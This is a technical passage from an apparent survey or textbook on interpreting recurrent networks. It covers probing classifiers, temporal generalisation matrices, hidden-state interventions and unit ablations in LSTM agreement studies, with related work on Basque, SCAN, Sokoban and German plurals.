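Number is much easier to decode from the upper layer (layer 1). More importantly, the accuracy for that layer's hidden state drops from 0.90 to 0.62 when the network gets the verb wrong. The study has no untrained baseline or control task, but this drop partly makes up for that. A classifier that worked out the number from traces the network never uses would have no obvious reason to fail on the same sentences as the network. Hupkes, who took part in the study, makes a similar argument in her thesis. The argument isn't conclusive, because some sentences may be harder for both the classifier and the network.

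Giulianelli and colleagues compare these accuracies with 50%, which is the right baseline only if half of the sentences have singular subjects. In Linzen's corpus, 68% of the subjects are singular. If the test sets have the same mix, always answering "singular" would be 68% accurate, which is higher than any classifier's accuracy on the failed sentences.

The averages also combine easy and hard positions. Accuracy is highest at or just after the subject and the verb, where the network has just read a word that is singular or plural. It falls in between. At the attractor, accuracy begins to differ between the two groups of sentences, and afterwards it recovers in the upper layer only when the network is right. Accuracy is above chance even before the subject, and Hupkes suspects that this is because earlier words can indicate the number, as "a" does for a singular noun.

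### Training at one word and testing at another

The dip in accuracy between subject and verb is puzzling, because a network that predicts the verb correctly must still encode the subject's number there. But the same classifier served all positions, so it could find the number only if the network stored it in the same form throughout. Low accuracy could mean that the number is gone or that its form has changed.

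Neuroscientists have the same problem with recordings of brain activity, and King and Dehaene described a solution in 2014, the temporal generalisation matrix. It works like this for sentences:

1. Collect sentences that have the subject, the attractor and the verb at the same positions.
2. Sort the network's saved activations by position.
3. Train a separate classifier on each position.
4. Test every classifier on every position, and write the accuracies in a table with one row for each training position and one column for each test position.

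An invented network with two units, A and B, reads three words after a subject, one per step. In the stable version, A is +1 after a plural subject and −1 after a singular one at every step, and B is unrelated to number. In the changing version, A holds the subject's number at step 1 and B holds it at step 2. At step 3, A holds it again, but with the sign reversed, so −1 now means plural. Whichever unit doesn't hold the number varies at random.

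| Trained at | Stable: tested at 1 | at 2 | at 3 | Changing: tested at 1 | at 2 | at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Step 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Step 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Both versions have perfect scores on the diagonal, where training and test positions match, and differ only in the other cells. If the code is stable, a classifier trained at one position in the block also works at the others, but if the code changes, it works only at the position where it was trained. *Ensemble representations reveal distinct neural coding of visual working memory* uses this contrast to interpret brain recordings. A single classifier trained on all three steps of the changing version could reach only 0.67, even though a separate classifier for each step reads the number perfectly.

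Researchers can also measure the stability. *Neural dynamics of phoneme sequences reveal position-invariant code for content and order* compares the average time each classifier stays above chance with the time the diagonal does. If the classifiers work for much less time than the diagonal stays above chance, the information persists but its form keeps changing.

### One code at the ends and another in between

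Giulianelli and colleagues made such a matrix for the cell state of the upper layer. They used sentences with the subject at step 0, an attractor at step 3 and the verb at step 6, as in "keys to the cabinet upstairs probably work". Seven positions give 49 accuracies. (They write of six time steps, but 0 to 6 makes seven.)

In the sentences that the network got right, the classifiers trained at steps 1 to 5 worked about equally well at all five steps, with a slight dip at the attractor. The classifiers trained at the subject and at the verb worked poorly elsewhere. Giulianelli and colleagues conclude that the network has at least two codes for number, a short-lived "surface" code around the subject and a longer-lasting "deep" one during the words that follow. The classifier from step 4 had the highest average accuracy across positions.

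The surface code may depend more on the current word than on time. Steps 0 and 6 are the two positions where the network has just read the word that matters for agreement. Linzen and colleagues found that the main direction of variation in their network's word vectors separated singular from plural nouns almost perfectly. A classifier trained at the subject could therefore learn to read the number of the current noun, which would not be evidence of memory. This explanation is easy to test, because such a classifier should give the attractor's number at step 3 and score far below chance there, even when the network goes on to get the verb right.

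They also compared the ten components at step 4 with a matrix of the same kind, training a classifier on each component and testing it on all ten. This is possible because each component is a vector of 650 numbers. For sentences that the network got right, Hupkes reports an accuracy of 0.92 for the upper hidden state and 0.90 for the upper cell state. A classifier trained on the cell state scored 0.85 on the hidden state, and one trained on the hidden state scored 0.89 on the cell state. When the network was wrong, no component in either layer reliably held the subject's number.

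The two upper states seem to represent number in a similar form, but the LSTM's equations make some similarity inevitable. Tanh keeps the sign of its input and the output gate is never negative, so every hidden unit has the same sign as its cell unit.

### Accuracy below chance

In the failed sentences, accuracy fell below chance at steps 4 and 5, after the attractor. A score clearly below 50% means that the classifier is systematically wrong, as the classifier from step 1 is at step 3 of the invented network. Giulianelli and colleagues instead take the low accuracy to mean that the network's states no longer contain any information about number, but without that information a classifier would score about 50%.

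In these sentences, the wrong answer is always the attractor's number, so a classifier that gives the subject's number 20% of the time gives the attractor's number the other 80%. The state does contain a number, but it is the wrong noun's. Because their language models did worse than chance on the hardest sentences, Linzen and colleagues similarly suggested that attractors actively confuse the network instead of making it guess.

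Low scores just before the verb also result from how the researchers chose the sentences. The network predicts the verb from the upper hidden state at step 5, and in every failed sentence it gives the wrong form a higher probability. A classifier that used the same direction in the hidden state as the output layer would therefore be wrong on nearly all of them. A high score there would have been more surprising, because the classifier would have found the correct number in a form the network didn't use.

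On the diagonal, accuracy for the failed sentences was already lower at steps 0 and 1, before the network had read any attractor. Giulianelli and colleagues conclude that an important part of the problem is how the network initially encodes the subject. On this account, the attractor displaces a subject number that was weakly encoded from the start.

The comparison is between different sentences, though, so the difference may come from the subjects themselves. Linzen and colleagues found that some errors came from nouns whose number is hard to determine, such as "aircraft", and from compounds such as "conservation refugees". Such subjects would be common among the failed sentences and hard to decode at step 0 for any network. Linzen's corpus also relies on an automatic parser to find the subjects. Where the parser picked the wrong noun, both the network and the classifier would appear to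 fail. Giulianelli and colleagues also ran a stronger test, in which they changed the network's state at the subject and checked whether the predicted verb changed.

### How the choice of sentences affects the result

A temporal generalisation matrix requires the subject, attractor and verb to be in the same positions in every sentence. If the attractor came at step 2 in some sentences and step 4 in others, "step 3" would have no consistent meaning. The matrix therefore covers only one sentence pattern. The simpler experiment, with one classifier for all positions, gave similar curves for other distances and attractor positions, which is some reassurance that the results are not specific to that pattern.

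Linzen's corpus, with about 1.35 million examples, is large enough to control for other nouns as well. Giulianelli and colleagues call nouns between the subject and verb "helpful nouns" if they match the subject in number. In "The keys to the cabinets are", a network that tracked only the latest noun would choose the right verb, and a classifier that read only the latest noun would give the right label, so such sentences can't show that the network remembers the subject.

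Because every sentence must contain an attractor with the opposite number from the subject, a classifier trained at step 4 could learn to decode the attractor's number and reverse it. It would then give the subject's number correctly even if the network had kept no information about the subject. The matrix makes this unlikely, since the classifiers trained at steps 1 and 2, before the attractor appeared, also worked at steps 4 and 5, and the step 4 classifier worked at those earlier steps.

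The small test sets limit how much detail the matrices can support. Giulianelli and colleagues aimed for 100 sentences in each group but accepted sets of 50 when they could not find that many. With 50 sentences, the 95% margin of error is about ±13 percentage points for an accuracy of 0.62 and about ±8 points for an accuracy of 0.90. The difference between the successful and the failed sentences is too large to be noise. The difference between 0.92 and 0.90 for the two upper states could easily be noise, and so could the finding that step 4 has the most general code. An accuracy of 0.45 would also be too close to 0.5 to count as below chance.

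### Decoding from wrong answers in Basque

A study of Basque from the same year seems to give a different picture of what a network contains when it fails. Ravfogel, Tyers and Goldberg (2018), in *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?*, chose Basque because its verbs agree with the subject, the object and the indirect object, and because its word order is fairly free. Suffixes on nouns mark their number and their case, which is their role in the sentence. The suffix *-ak* can mark a singular subject of a verb that has an object, or a plural object, so "pertsonak zuhaitzak ikusten ditu" can mean that the person sees the trees or that the tree sees the people.

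Ravfogel and colleagues trained an LSTM on Basque sentences, which it read in both directions. Its first task was to predict the grammatical numbers that a missing verb should agree with. It was right 87.1% of the time for the subjects of verbs with an object, compared with over 99% for ordinary sentences in English. Basque often omits these subjects, so the sentence doesn't always contain the answer. For a second task, the researchers therefore removed the suffixes from the nouns, left the verbs intact and trained the network to restore the suffixes.

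They then trained classifiers with two hidden layers to decode number and case from this second network. On words for which the network had restored the right suffix, the classifiers got the number right 95.0% of the time and the case 93.5%. Always guessing the most common value would give 67.3% and 61.7%. The high scores are mostly unsurprising, because the network predicts the suffix from the same hidden state, and most suffixes determine both number and case. Words ending in *-ak* are a better test, since the network can restore that suffix without distinguishing its two meanings. The classifier still told the two meanings apart 91.2% of the time, compared with 65.4% for guessing.

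On words where the network chose the wrong suffix, the classifiers scored 74.7% for number and 69.7% for case. Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that the state still contains much of the information needed for the right answer. They give no guessing baseline for these words, but if it is close to the baseline for the other words, the classifiers beat it by only about 8 points. A wrong suffix can also be partly right, as when the network chooses *-a* instead of *-ari*, which is the wrong case but the correct number because both suffixes are singular.

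The apparent conflict with the English results comes largely from how the researchers trained their classifiers. Ravfogel and colleagues trained this classifier on the failed words, while Giulianelli and colleagues did not train a separate one for failed sentences. Suppose a network stores the opposite number in 80% of its failures. A classifier trained on ordinary sentences will score 20% on those failures, but one trained on failures can learn to reverse the answer and score 80%. A network that stores the wrong number could therefore produce a score like 74.7%, so the score isn't evidence that the right number was available to the output layer.

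Another experiment in the Basque study is closer to the English design, because it uses one classifier for both groups of words. Ravfogel and colleagues suspected that the network links each noun to the nearest verb, whether or not the two belong together. They trained classifiers to predict from a word's hidden state whether the word is grammatically connected to the nearest verb. For sentences with the verb *da* ("is"), a linear classifier was right for 70.2% of the words whose suffix the network had restored correctly and 56.2% of the others. Always guessing the more common answer would have been right 62.4% of the time. A classifier with one hidden layer had a smaller gap, scoring 75.6% and 69.3%, perhaps because it computed some of the connections itself.

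## Changing the hidden state with the trained classifier

The classifiers that read subject number from an LSTM did worst on the sentences where the LSTM chose the wrong verb. This suggests that the network uses the information the classifiers find. But a network can store information that has no effect on its output, and a classifier will decode that too. To find out whether the network uses a value, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes.

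### Information that a network stores but does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained recurrent networks on data in which a certain property could not help with the task, then checked whether a classifier could still decode that property. The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. A bidirectional LSTM represented each sentence as the average of its hidden states, and a further layer made the decision from the two resulting vectors.

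They kept only the training pairs in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense, so that tense never varied and recording it would not help the network. They built two similar training sets, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects. For comparison, they trained networks on equally large samples of the full data, where all three properties varied. The table shows the percentage of cases in which a classifier with one hidden layer decoded each property correctly from the sentence vectors. Guessing would score 50 percent.

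| Word vectors at the start | Training data | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | Property varies | 82.9 | 79.5 | 76.1 |
| Pre-trained | Property constant | 82.8 | 78.8 | 75.5 |
| Random | Property varies | 63.8 | 68.5 | 63.9 |
| Random | Property constant | 63.1 | 69.1 | 63.8 |

Keeping the property constant made almost no difference. Scores were about 10 to 20 points lower when the networks started from random word vectors instead of pre-trained ones, which already encode tense and number. Even then, the classifiers scored well above chance on properties that the task did not require.

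The "constant" data may have contained a little variation, because a parser and a few rules selected the sentences, and their labels agreed with the benchmark's on only 88 to 89% of sentences. A second experiment avoids this problem by using artificial strings. The network read two strings of the letters a, b and c and had to decide whether they began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a c at a random later position in half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the task, but a classifier could still predict from the network's final state whether a string contained one, with accuracy considerably above chance.

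Training adjusts weights to reduce errors, and irrelevant information in the hidden state causes no errors as long as the output layer ignores it. Training therefore does little to remove this information unless the network needs the space. When Ravichander and colleagues varied the size of the network from 10 to 600 units, the classifiers were less accurate on the smaller networks, although the networks did their task equally well. Irrelevant information is therefore less of a concern for the arithmetic GRU, which has 15 units, than for the language model in the agreement studies, which has 650 units in each layer.

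Control tasks do not solve this problem. Hupkes points out that a high score on random labels shows that the classifier could have worked out the answer by itself, but not whether it did, or whether the network uses the information. She and her co-authors therefore used their classifiers to change the network's hidden state.

### One gradient step on the hidden state

Normally, training a classifier changes its weights while the network's activations stay fixed. Giulianelli and colleagues instead kept the classifier's weights fixed and changed the activations to bring its prediction closer to the correct label.

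For a logistic classifier, the calculation is short. Let $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$ be the probability that the classifier gives to "plural" for a hidden state $h$. The label $y$ is 1 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one. The usual loss is

$$L = -\,y \log p - (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

The derivative of this loss with respect to $w \cdot h + b$ is $p - y$, and the derivative of $w \cdot h + b$ with respect to $h$ is $w$. The gradient is therefore

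$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = (p - y)\,w$$

A step of size $\eta$ against the gradient gives the new state

$$h' = h + \eta\,(y - p)\,w$$

The state moves along the classifier's weight vector, towards plural if $y$ is 1 and towards singular if $y$ is 0. It moves further when the classifier's prediction was further from $y$.

For example, suppose a network has two hidden units and the classifier has $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = 0$. After a plural subject, the state is $h = (-0.5, 0.5)$. Then $w \cdot h = -1.5$ and $p = 0.18$, so the classifier wrongly classifies the subject as singular. With $\eta = 0.5$, the update adds $0.5 \times 0.82 = 0.41$ times $w$ to the state, which moves it to about $(0.32, 0.09)$. Then $w \cdot h' = 0.54$ and $p = 0.63$, so the classifier classifies the subject as plural.

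The effect of a given step size $\eta$ also depends on the size of the weights, because one step changes $w \cdot h$ by $\eta\,(y-p)\,\lVert w \rVert^2$. In the example, $\lVert w \rVert^2$ is 5 and the change is 2.04. If the weights were ten times smaller, $p$ would start at 0.463 and the same $\eta$ would raise it only to 0.466.

Giulianelli and colleagues describe their error as the difference between the predicted and the correct label, and call the update the delta rule. The formula above is the natural reading of their method, but they do not specify the classifier's form. They also do not specify the size of its weights, so we cannot tell how far the states moved from their $\eta$ of 0.5, which they chose by trial.

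They trained four classifiers, one for the hidden state and one for the cell state of each layer, on Wikipedia sentences with five words between subject and verb. They then ran the language model on Gulordava's English test sentences and stopped it right after the subject, where their earlier analysis had found that the number was already badly encoded in the sentences the model got wrong. They changed each of the four vectors by one gradient step, using the correct number as the label, and let the network read the rest of the sentence normally.

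### What the step changed

After the intervention, the network's accuracy in choosing the right verb form rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on the original sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the nonsense versions.

With 41 original sentences and 369 nonsense ones, these gains amount to 3 and 18 more correct sentences. The gain of three is weak evidence, because if the step had only disturbed the network at random and exactly three sentences had changed, all three would have improved one time in eight. The 18 nonsense sentences are stronger evidence, but the 369 are not independent tests, since each original has nine nonsense versions with the same structure. Still, the direction the classifiers learned from Wikipedia worked on this test set, although their training data included none of its sentences and no nonsense.

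Giulianelli and colleagues also measured how well classifiers could decode number after the step. Accuracy at the subject inevitably rose for the hidden and cell states, because the step moves them towards the correct answer. But the improvement lasted while the network read the following words, and in some cases it grew. It also appeared in the gates, which the researchers had not changed.

The effect on the gates is the more informative of these results. A shift in the cell state can persist because the forget gates are open, even if nothing in the network responds to it. But the gates depend on the previous hidden state through their own weights, so if number becomes easier to decode from the gates, those weights must respond to the part of the state that changed.

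The step hardly changed the rest of the network's behaviour. On a small set of sentences, Giulianelli and colleagues compared perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts each word, with and without the step, and found no strong differences. They print the scores for one sentence, "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", whose subject is the singular "estimate". The scores are negative, so they are presumably log probabilities, and values closer to zero mean a likelier word.

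| | issued | in | 2003 | suggests | suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the step | −8.47 | −1.24 | −3.95 | −5.75 | −5.70 |
| With the step | −8.47 | −1.27 | −3.97 | −5.69 | −6.44 |

Before the step, the network gave the wrong form, "suggest", a slightly higher probability than the correct form, "suggests". Afterwards, if the scores are natural logarithms, "suggests" was about twice as likely as "suggest". Nearly all of the change came from "suggest" becoming less likely. The scores of the words in between stayed almost the same, as one would expect from a small change that affects mainly grammatical number.

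Average perplexity is a rather insensitive check, though, because most small changes to the 650 values in the hidden state will leave most predictions about as good as before, whether or not they affect grammatical number.

### How much the result proves

Hupkes concludes that the information the classifiers learned is causally linked to the model's behaviour. The evidence suggests this, but the design has some gaps.

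The researchers supplied the correct label, so the network did not improve on its own and only had to carry the answer from the subject to the verb. Using the method to improve a language model would require another source for the number of each subject, such as a parser. The causal test is still valid, because the correct label would not have helped if the network ignored the direction $w$. However, the remaining errors may be more informative than the improvement. Even with the answer supplied at the subject, the network got 6 of the 41 original sentences and 90 of the 369 nonsense sentences wrong. In those cases, the change to the hidden state may have been too small, or an attractor may have overwritten the number later.

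Giulianelli and colleagues also report no control with a random direction. In the example above, the two verb forms were so close before the step that almost any disturbance could have reversed their order. A step of the same length in a random direction would show how many sentences change for that reason alone. But this control is easy to pass, because in a space with 650 dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given one, and a random step would typically move the classifier's score only about 4% as far as a step along $w$. A stricter control would use the weights of a classifier trained on something else that the state encodes, such as tense. If steps along that direction changed the verb's number as often as steps along $w$ do, the network would be reacting to disturbance in general.

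The most important missing test is a push towards the wrong number. The correct label produces large steps only where the classifier was wrong. If the classifier already gives 0.98 to the right answer, the step is only $0.02\,\eta w$. With the wrong label, the step would be $-0.98\,\eta w$, 49 times as long, and the network should start to make errors on sentences it used to get right. The network got 32 of the original sentences right and only 9 wrong, so this test would also have had more cases.

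Even a perfect result would not show exactly what the network uses. Suppose that unit A holds the subject's number, unit B holds a copy that does not affect the output, and the classifier gives both the same weight. The step then moves both units, but the verb changes only because of A. The experiment would show that the direction $w$ overlaps with something the network uses, but not which part of $w$ matters. If the classifier had put all its weight on B instead, the step would not change the verb at all, although the network does use the number. A failed intervention is therefore weak evidence that the network does not use a variable.

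Later designs fill some of these gaps. In a counterfactual flip, researchers move the state to the other side of the classifier's boundary, whatever the correct answer is. In the two-unit example, mirroring $(-0.5, 0.5)$ across the boundary gives $(0.7, -0.1)$, which changes $p$ from 0.18 to 0.82, and the predicted verb should change with it. To remove a linear subspace, they move the state onto the boundary, to $(0.1, 0.2)$, where $p$ is 0.5. They then train a new classifier on the changed states, remove the direction it finds, and repeat until no linear classifier does better than guessing. If the network still chooses the right verb, it did not need the linearly encoded number. In a swap, they put the state after "the keys" from one run into a run on "the key". This needs no classifier, but the swapped state also carries everything else that differs between the inputs, so the inputs should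 differ only in number.

If a network does its task equally well after a property is removed, it did not need that property, but worse performance does not necessarily mean the property was important, because the removal may have damaged something else. Ravichander and colleagues describe this asymmetry for a related method, in which they trained networks to suppress a property. Their attempts did not fully suppress the properties.

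### Replacing one word inside an encoding

A stronger test than correcting errors is to give the network a new value and predict exactly what it will then produce. Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, did this with a GRU trained on SCAN, an artificial task of turning commands into actions. For example, "jump opposite left" means turning left twice and then jumping. An encoder network turns the command into a vector of 100 numbers, and a decoder network produces the actions from that vector. Together they got 98.47% of new commands entirely right.

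Like McCoy and colleagues, they treated the vector as a sum of parts, each combining a word with its role. But McCoy and colleagues' hand-designed role schemes worked poorly on SCAN. When the decoder received vectors built with the best of these schemes, which based roles on the neighbouring words, it produced the right actions for 44.00% of commands. With the others, it did so for about 11% or fewer.

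So Soulos and colleagues trained another network, called ROLE, to find the roles. An LSTM inside ROLE reads the command and assigns each word a mixture of 50 role vectors. Vectors built this way gave the right actions for 94.83% of commands. ROLE's training also favoured a single role for each word, and when the researchers refitted the vectors with exactly one role per word, accuracy was still 92.44%.

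People could interpret these roles. Role 30 occurred only with the word "and", and role 17 only in commands that contain "after". In those commands, the last word before "after" always had role 8, and the last word of the command had role 46. "Twice" or "thrice" would appear in these positions. Soulos and colleagues wrote rules for predicting the roles, based on the training commands alone, and the rules matched ROLE's choices exactly on 98.7% of the test commands.

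They then changed one word at a time in the GRU's own encoding. Since the parts simply add up, replacing "opposite" with "around" in a role with vector $r$ gives

$$e' = e + M \cdot \mathrm{flatten}\big((f_{\text{around}} - f_{\text{opposite}}) \otimes r\big)$$

where $e$ is the encoding, the $f$ vectors stand for the words, and $M$ is the linear map that ROLE learned. Without reading a new command, the decoder should now produce the actions for "jump around left". If a replacement would change the roles of other words, the researchers updated those as well.

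In one example, Soulos and colleagues started with "run left twice after jump opposite right thrice" and cumulatively replaced "run" with "look", "jump" with "walk", "left" with "right", "twice" with "thrice" and "opposite" with "around". The decoder produced the correct actions after every replacement. Across all test cases, accuracy remained high even after long series of replacements.

Unlike the agreement experiment, this design uses a new value that has nothing to do with the correct answer for the original command, so the decoder can produce the expected actions only if it reads the changed part. The expected output is also so specific that a random disturbance would hardly ever produce it.

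ROLE reads the command itself, so its LSTM can work out the roles without the GRU's encoder. We therefore know that the finished encoding has this structure and that the decoder uses it, but not how the encoder builds it word by word. Soulos and colleagues leave this for future work and suggest analysing the encodings of unfinished commands. SCAN also follows strict rules that favour such a structure. The same method found little evidence of it in four models that encode English sentences. On InferSent, for example, ROLE's error was 0.000405, compared with 0.000434 for a scheme that ignores word order.

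### Plans inside a game-playing network

Researchers have also used probes and interventions to study recurrent networks that act, in this case by playing Sokoban, a game in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid of walls and floors. The player can only push boxes, not pull them, so a careless push can make a level impossible to solve, and a good player has to plan.

The network in these studies is a convolutional LSTM. It has the same gates as an ordinary LSTM, but its state is a grid with a vector for every square, and each update combines a square only with its surroundings. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) describes the full architecture, which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. The network stacks several of these layers and runs through all of them several times before each move, feeding the top layer's output back to the bottom layer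 for the next pass. With three layers and three passes, it can do nine layers of computation per move. An extra connection carries a summary of the whole grid to the next pass, so distant squares can quickly influence one another.

Nothing forces this network to plan, since it learns from rewards alone. The first evidence that it does plan came from its behaviour. The study compares the network's success with and without eight extra steps to process a level before its first move. The benefit of the extra steps appeared within the first 70 million steps of training, then grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the network no longer needed extra time for them. Extra time would also help a network that does some other useful computation, so this benefit doesn't show what the network computes in those steps.

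*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses probes to look for the agent's plan, and then uses the probes' vectors to change it. Some interventions change only where the agent plans to walk, and others only where it plans to push boxes. As a baseline, the study repeats the interventions with random probes, the control that the agreement experiment lacked.

The results depended on the layer. In layer 2, changing the walking plan was highly successful, but changing the box plan worked no better than using random probes. In layer 3, changing the box plan was much more successful than changing the walking plan. The study suggests that the network detects conflicts between its plans in layer 2, or between layers 2 and 3. On this account, if the agent suddenly plans to step onto a particular square, the network detects a conflict with the short-sighted move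 it was about to make and changes that move. In layer 3, the network would no longer check for conflicts but would still update the routes of the boxes.

Without the baseline, someone could have mistaken the small effect of the box interventions in layer 2 for a real one. The explanation for the differences between layers is less certain than the differences themselves, because it depends partly on failed interventions. These can fail for other reasons, such as a step that is too small or a later computation that overwrites the change. The layers also form a loop, so a change in layer 3 reaches layer 2 in the next pass. A conflict check in layer 2 should therefore still have a chance to respond to the change, unless layer 1 has already replaced the changed plan.

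### Features behind German plurals

German nouns form their plurals in several ways, such as *Hund, Hunde* (dogs), *Frau, Frauen* (women), *Kind, Kinder* (children) and *Auto, Autos* (cars). According to *A Comprehensive Comparison of Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of Inflection* (2022), several of these patterns apply to new words, but none covers a majority of nouns. This makes German plurals an important test for neural networks, because a network cannot succeed by learning one regular ending and a list of exceptions. Linguists have written rules that predict the ending from features of the noun.

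Dankers, Langedijk and colleagues (2021), in *Generalising to German Plural Noun Classes*, tested whether recurrent networks rely on the same features. They combined diagnostic classifiers with behavioural tests, an analysis of the networks' representations and causal interventions. The classifier alone would be weak evidence for such a hypothesis. For example, a noun's grammatical gender helps to predict its plural, and earlier networks that formed German plurals were sensitive to it. But a network that receives the gender as part of its input could keep it in its hidden state without using it, just as Ravichander's networks kept a useless c.

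Dankers and colleagues conclude that their networks rely on features that are also key predictors in the rule-based models. They found that the networks learned shortcuts too, which they consider an obstacle to using such networks as models of how people generalise. The two findings are compatible, since a network can use these features in some cases and shortcuts in others. Intervening on one of the features would then change the ending for only some nouns, and the average effect would hide the difference between nouns.

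### Making the hypothesis part of the training

The interventions so far changed the activations of a finished network. Hupkes and Zuidema proposed a more permanent change at a 2017 workshop, under the name "symbolic guidance". They used the target values of a hypothesis as an additional training signal, so that the network learns to keep those values while it learns its task. For the arithmetic networks, with $y_t$ as the running total after token $t$ and $T$ as the number of tokens, such a loss can take the form

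$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(w \cdot h_t + b - y_t\big)^2$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how strongly the hypothesis affects the loss. The classifier's error now passes back into the network's own weights, which is not allowed in the ordinary procedure. The combined loss that Bhattamishra and colleagues used for Dyck-2 works the same way.

This should help because an arithmetic network normally gets only one error signal for each expression, after the last token. An L7 expression has 25 tokens, so the running total provides 25 signals, most of them close to the steps that caused the errors. The benefit should be largest for simple RNNs, whose error signals fade quickly with distance. Hupkes later used a similar idea in another part of her thesis, where an extra loss guides a network's attention, the component that determines which input words get the most weight.

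If a guided network learns faster or generalises better, the strategy suits the architecture and is useful for the task. But this is no evidence that networks trained without guidance follow the same strategy, which diagnosis is meant to test.

The extra loss does not force the guided network to use the values it stores. The network could keep a perfect running total along one direction of its hidden state and compute its answer from other directions. This would be redundant in the arithmetic task, because the last running total is the answer and the output layer could read it directly. A variable such as the scope of a minus has no such direct link to the output. To find out whether the network uses a stored value, researchers would still have to change that value in the trained network and check whether the answer changes.

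## Removing single units that carry number or sentence structure

Ablation works in the opposite order from a diagnostic classifier. Researchers set a unit's activation to zero while the network reads, measure how much worse the network performs its task, and only then ask what the unit encodes.

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) silenced each of the 1,300 units in Gulordava's English language model in turn and repeated an agreement test each time. Giulianelli and colleagues had studied the same LSTM with classifiers.

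### Two units out of 1,300

Natural sentences differ in too many ways to show which kinds of sentence depend on a given unit, so Lakretz and colleagues generated their own from short word lists. The simplest pattern was "the boy greets the guy". Three others added adverbs before the verb ("probably", "most probably" or "openly and deliberately"), and the rest added a phrase there ("near Pat", "near the car" or "near the car kindly"). The researchers varied whether the subject and the noun in the phrase were singular or plural, and generated 600 sentences for each combination.

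Two units in the upper layer, 776 and 988, had unusually large effects when removed. The table shows every case in which removing one of them lowered accuracy by at least 10 percentage points. A dash means the drop was smaller. All figures are percentages of correct verb forms, and guessing would give 50%.

| Between subject and verb | Subject | Other noun | Intact | Without 776 | Without 988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
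| openly and deliberately | singular | none | 98.7 | – | 82.0 |
| openly and deliberately | plural | none | 99.3 | 79.2 | – |
| near Pat | plural | singular | 68.9 | 39.9 | – |
| near the cars | singular | plural | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| near the car | plural | singular | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| near the cars | plural | plural | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| near the cars kindly | singular | plural | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
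| near the car kindly | plural | singular | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
| Linzen's Wikipedia sentences | mixed | mixed | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

Removing unit 776 lowered the network's accuracy only on sentences with a plural subject, and removing unit 988 lowered it only on sentences with a singular subject. Lakretz and colleagues therefore call 776 the plural unit and 988 the singular unit. Removing any other single unit did not consistently reduce accuracy to near chance on sentences with an attractor.

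Removing the singular unit made little difference on Linzen's sentences, which they take as a reason to use constructed sentences. In the table, the singular unit matters mainly when a plural attractor follows a singular subject, while the plural unit matters even when both nouns are plural. Most natural sentences have no attractor, so averaging over them probably hides the singular unit's role.

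### How the gates hold a number

Ablation shows that the network needs these units but not how they work, so Lakretz and colleagues recorded the units' gates and cell states. In an LSTM, a unit's new cell value is the forget gate times the old cell value plus the input gate times the candidate value. Its hidden value is the output gate times the tanh of the new cell value.

To carry a number across an attractor, the unit has to clear its old content at the subject, store the subject's number, block further input until the verb, and output the number just before the verb. The example below shows how the singular unit could do this for "the boy near the cars greets", using invented values that follow the recorded pattern.

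| Word read | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | Cell state | Output gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| boy | 0 | 1 | −0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| near | 1 | 0.3 | −0.9 | −1.17 | 0 |
| the | 1 | 0 | any | −1.17 | 0 |
| cars | 1 | 0 | any | −1.17 | 1 |

The input gate is closed at "cars", so the word has no effect on the cell. The hidden value after "cars" is tanh(−1.17), about −0.82. The unit has negative output weights to singular verb forms, so a negative value makes "greets" more likely.

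The recorded gates differed from the ideal solution only in that the input gate did not close completely until a step after the subject, as in the second row. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns such as "car dealers", where the number comes from the second word. The late closing may also explain how the cell reached values below −1, since a candidate always lies between −1 and 1.

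When the subject is plural, the singular unit's input gate stays closed and its cell state stays near zero. Setting the unit to zero therefore changes almost nothing, which explains why each ablation harms only one kind of subject.

### Units that follow the latest noun

Removing any single unit did little harm to the network's performance on sentences such as "the boy probably greets the guy", so other units must be able to carry number over short distances. To look for them, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the network's cell states at the subject, leaving out the two number units, and tested it at every later word of sentences with an attractor.

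The model worked well up to the word before the attractor. At the attractor, its area under the ROC curve fell to about 0, so it predicted the opposite number almost every time. Models trained on either number unit alone stayed accurate throughout.

This shows that, outside the two number units, a classifier trained at the subject reads the number of the latest noun, not a memory of the subject's number. The temporal generalisation matrix of Giulianelli and colleagues had left open which of the two it reads.

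Lakretz and colleagues identified ten such short-range units, whose output weights also separate singular from plural verbs. Removing all ten together harmed agreement in the easy sentences significantly more than removing random groups of ten units. They drew 1,000 random groups to control for the general damage of losing ten units.

They also noticed that the long-range units nearly always held the right number, even when the network chose the wrong verb. They did not quantify this, but it complicates Giulianelli and colleagues' finding that classifiers tended to give the attractor's number on sentences the network got wrong. A linear classifier on 650 units adds up evidence from all of them, so ten units that follow the attractor can outweigh one that still holds the subject's number. The network may therefore have still held the right number in those sentences.

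### From tree depth to a unit that controls the gates

The number units require information about when the verb is due, which depends on the structure of the sentence. Lakretz and colleagues suspected that other units track that structure and control the number units' gates. Ablation alone does not identify such units, so the researchers started with decoding.

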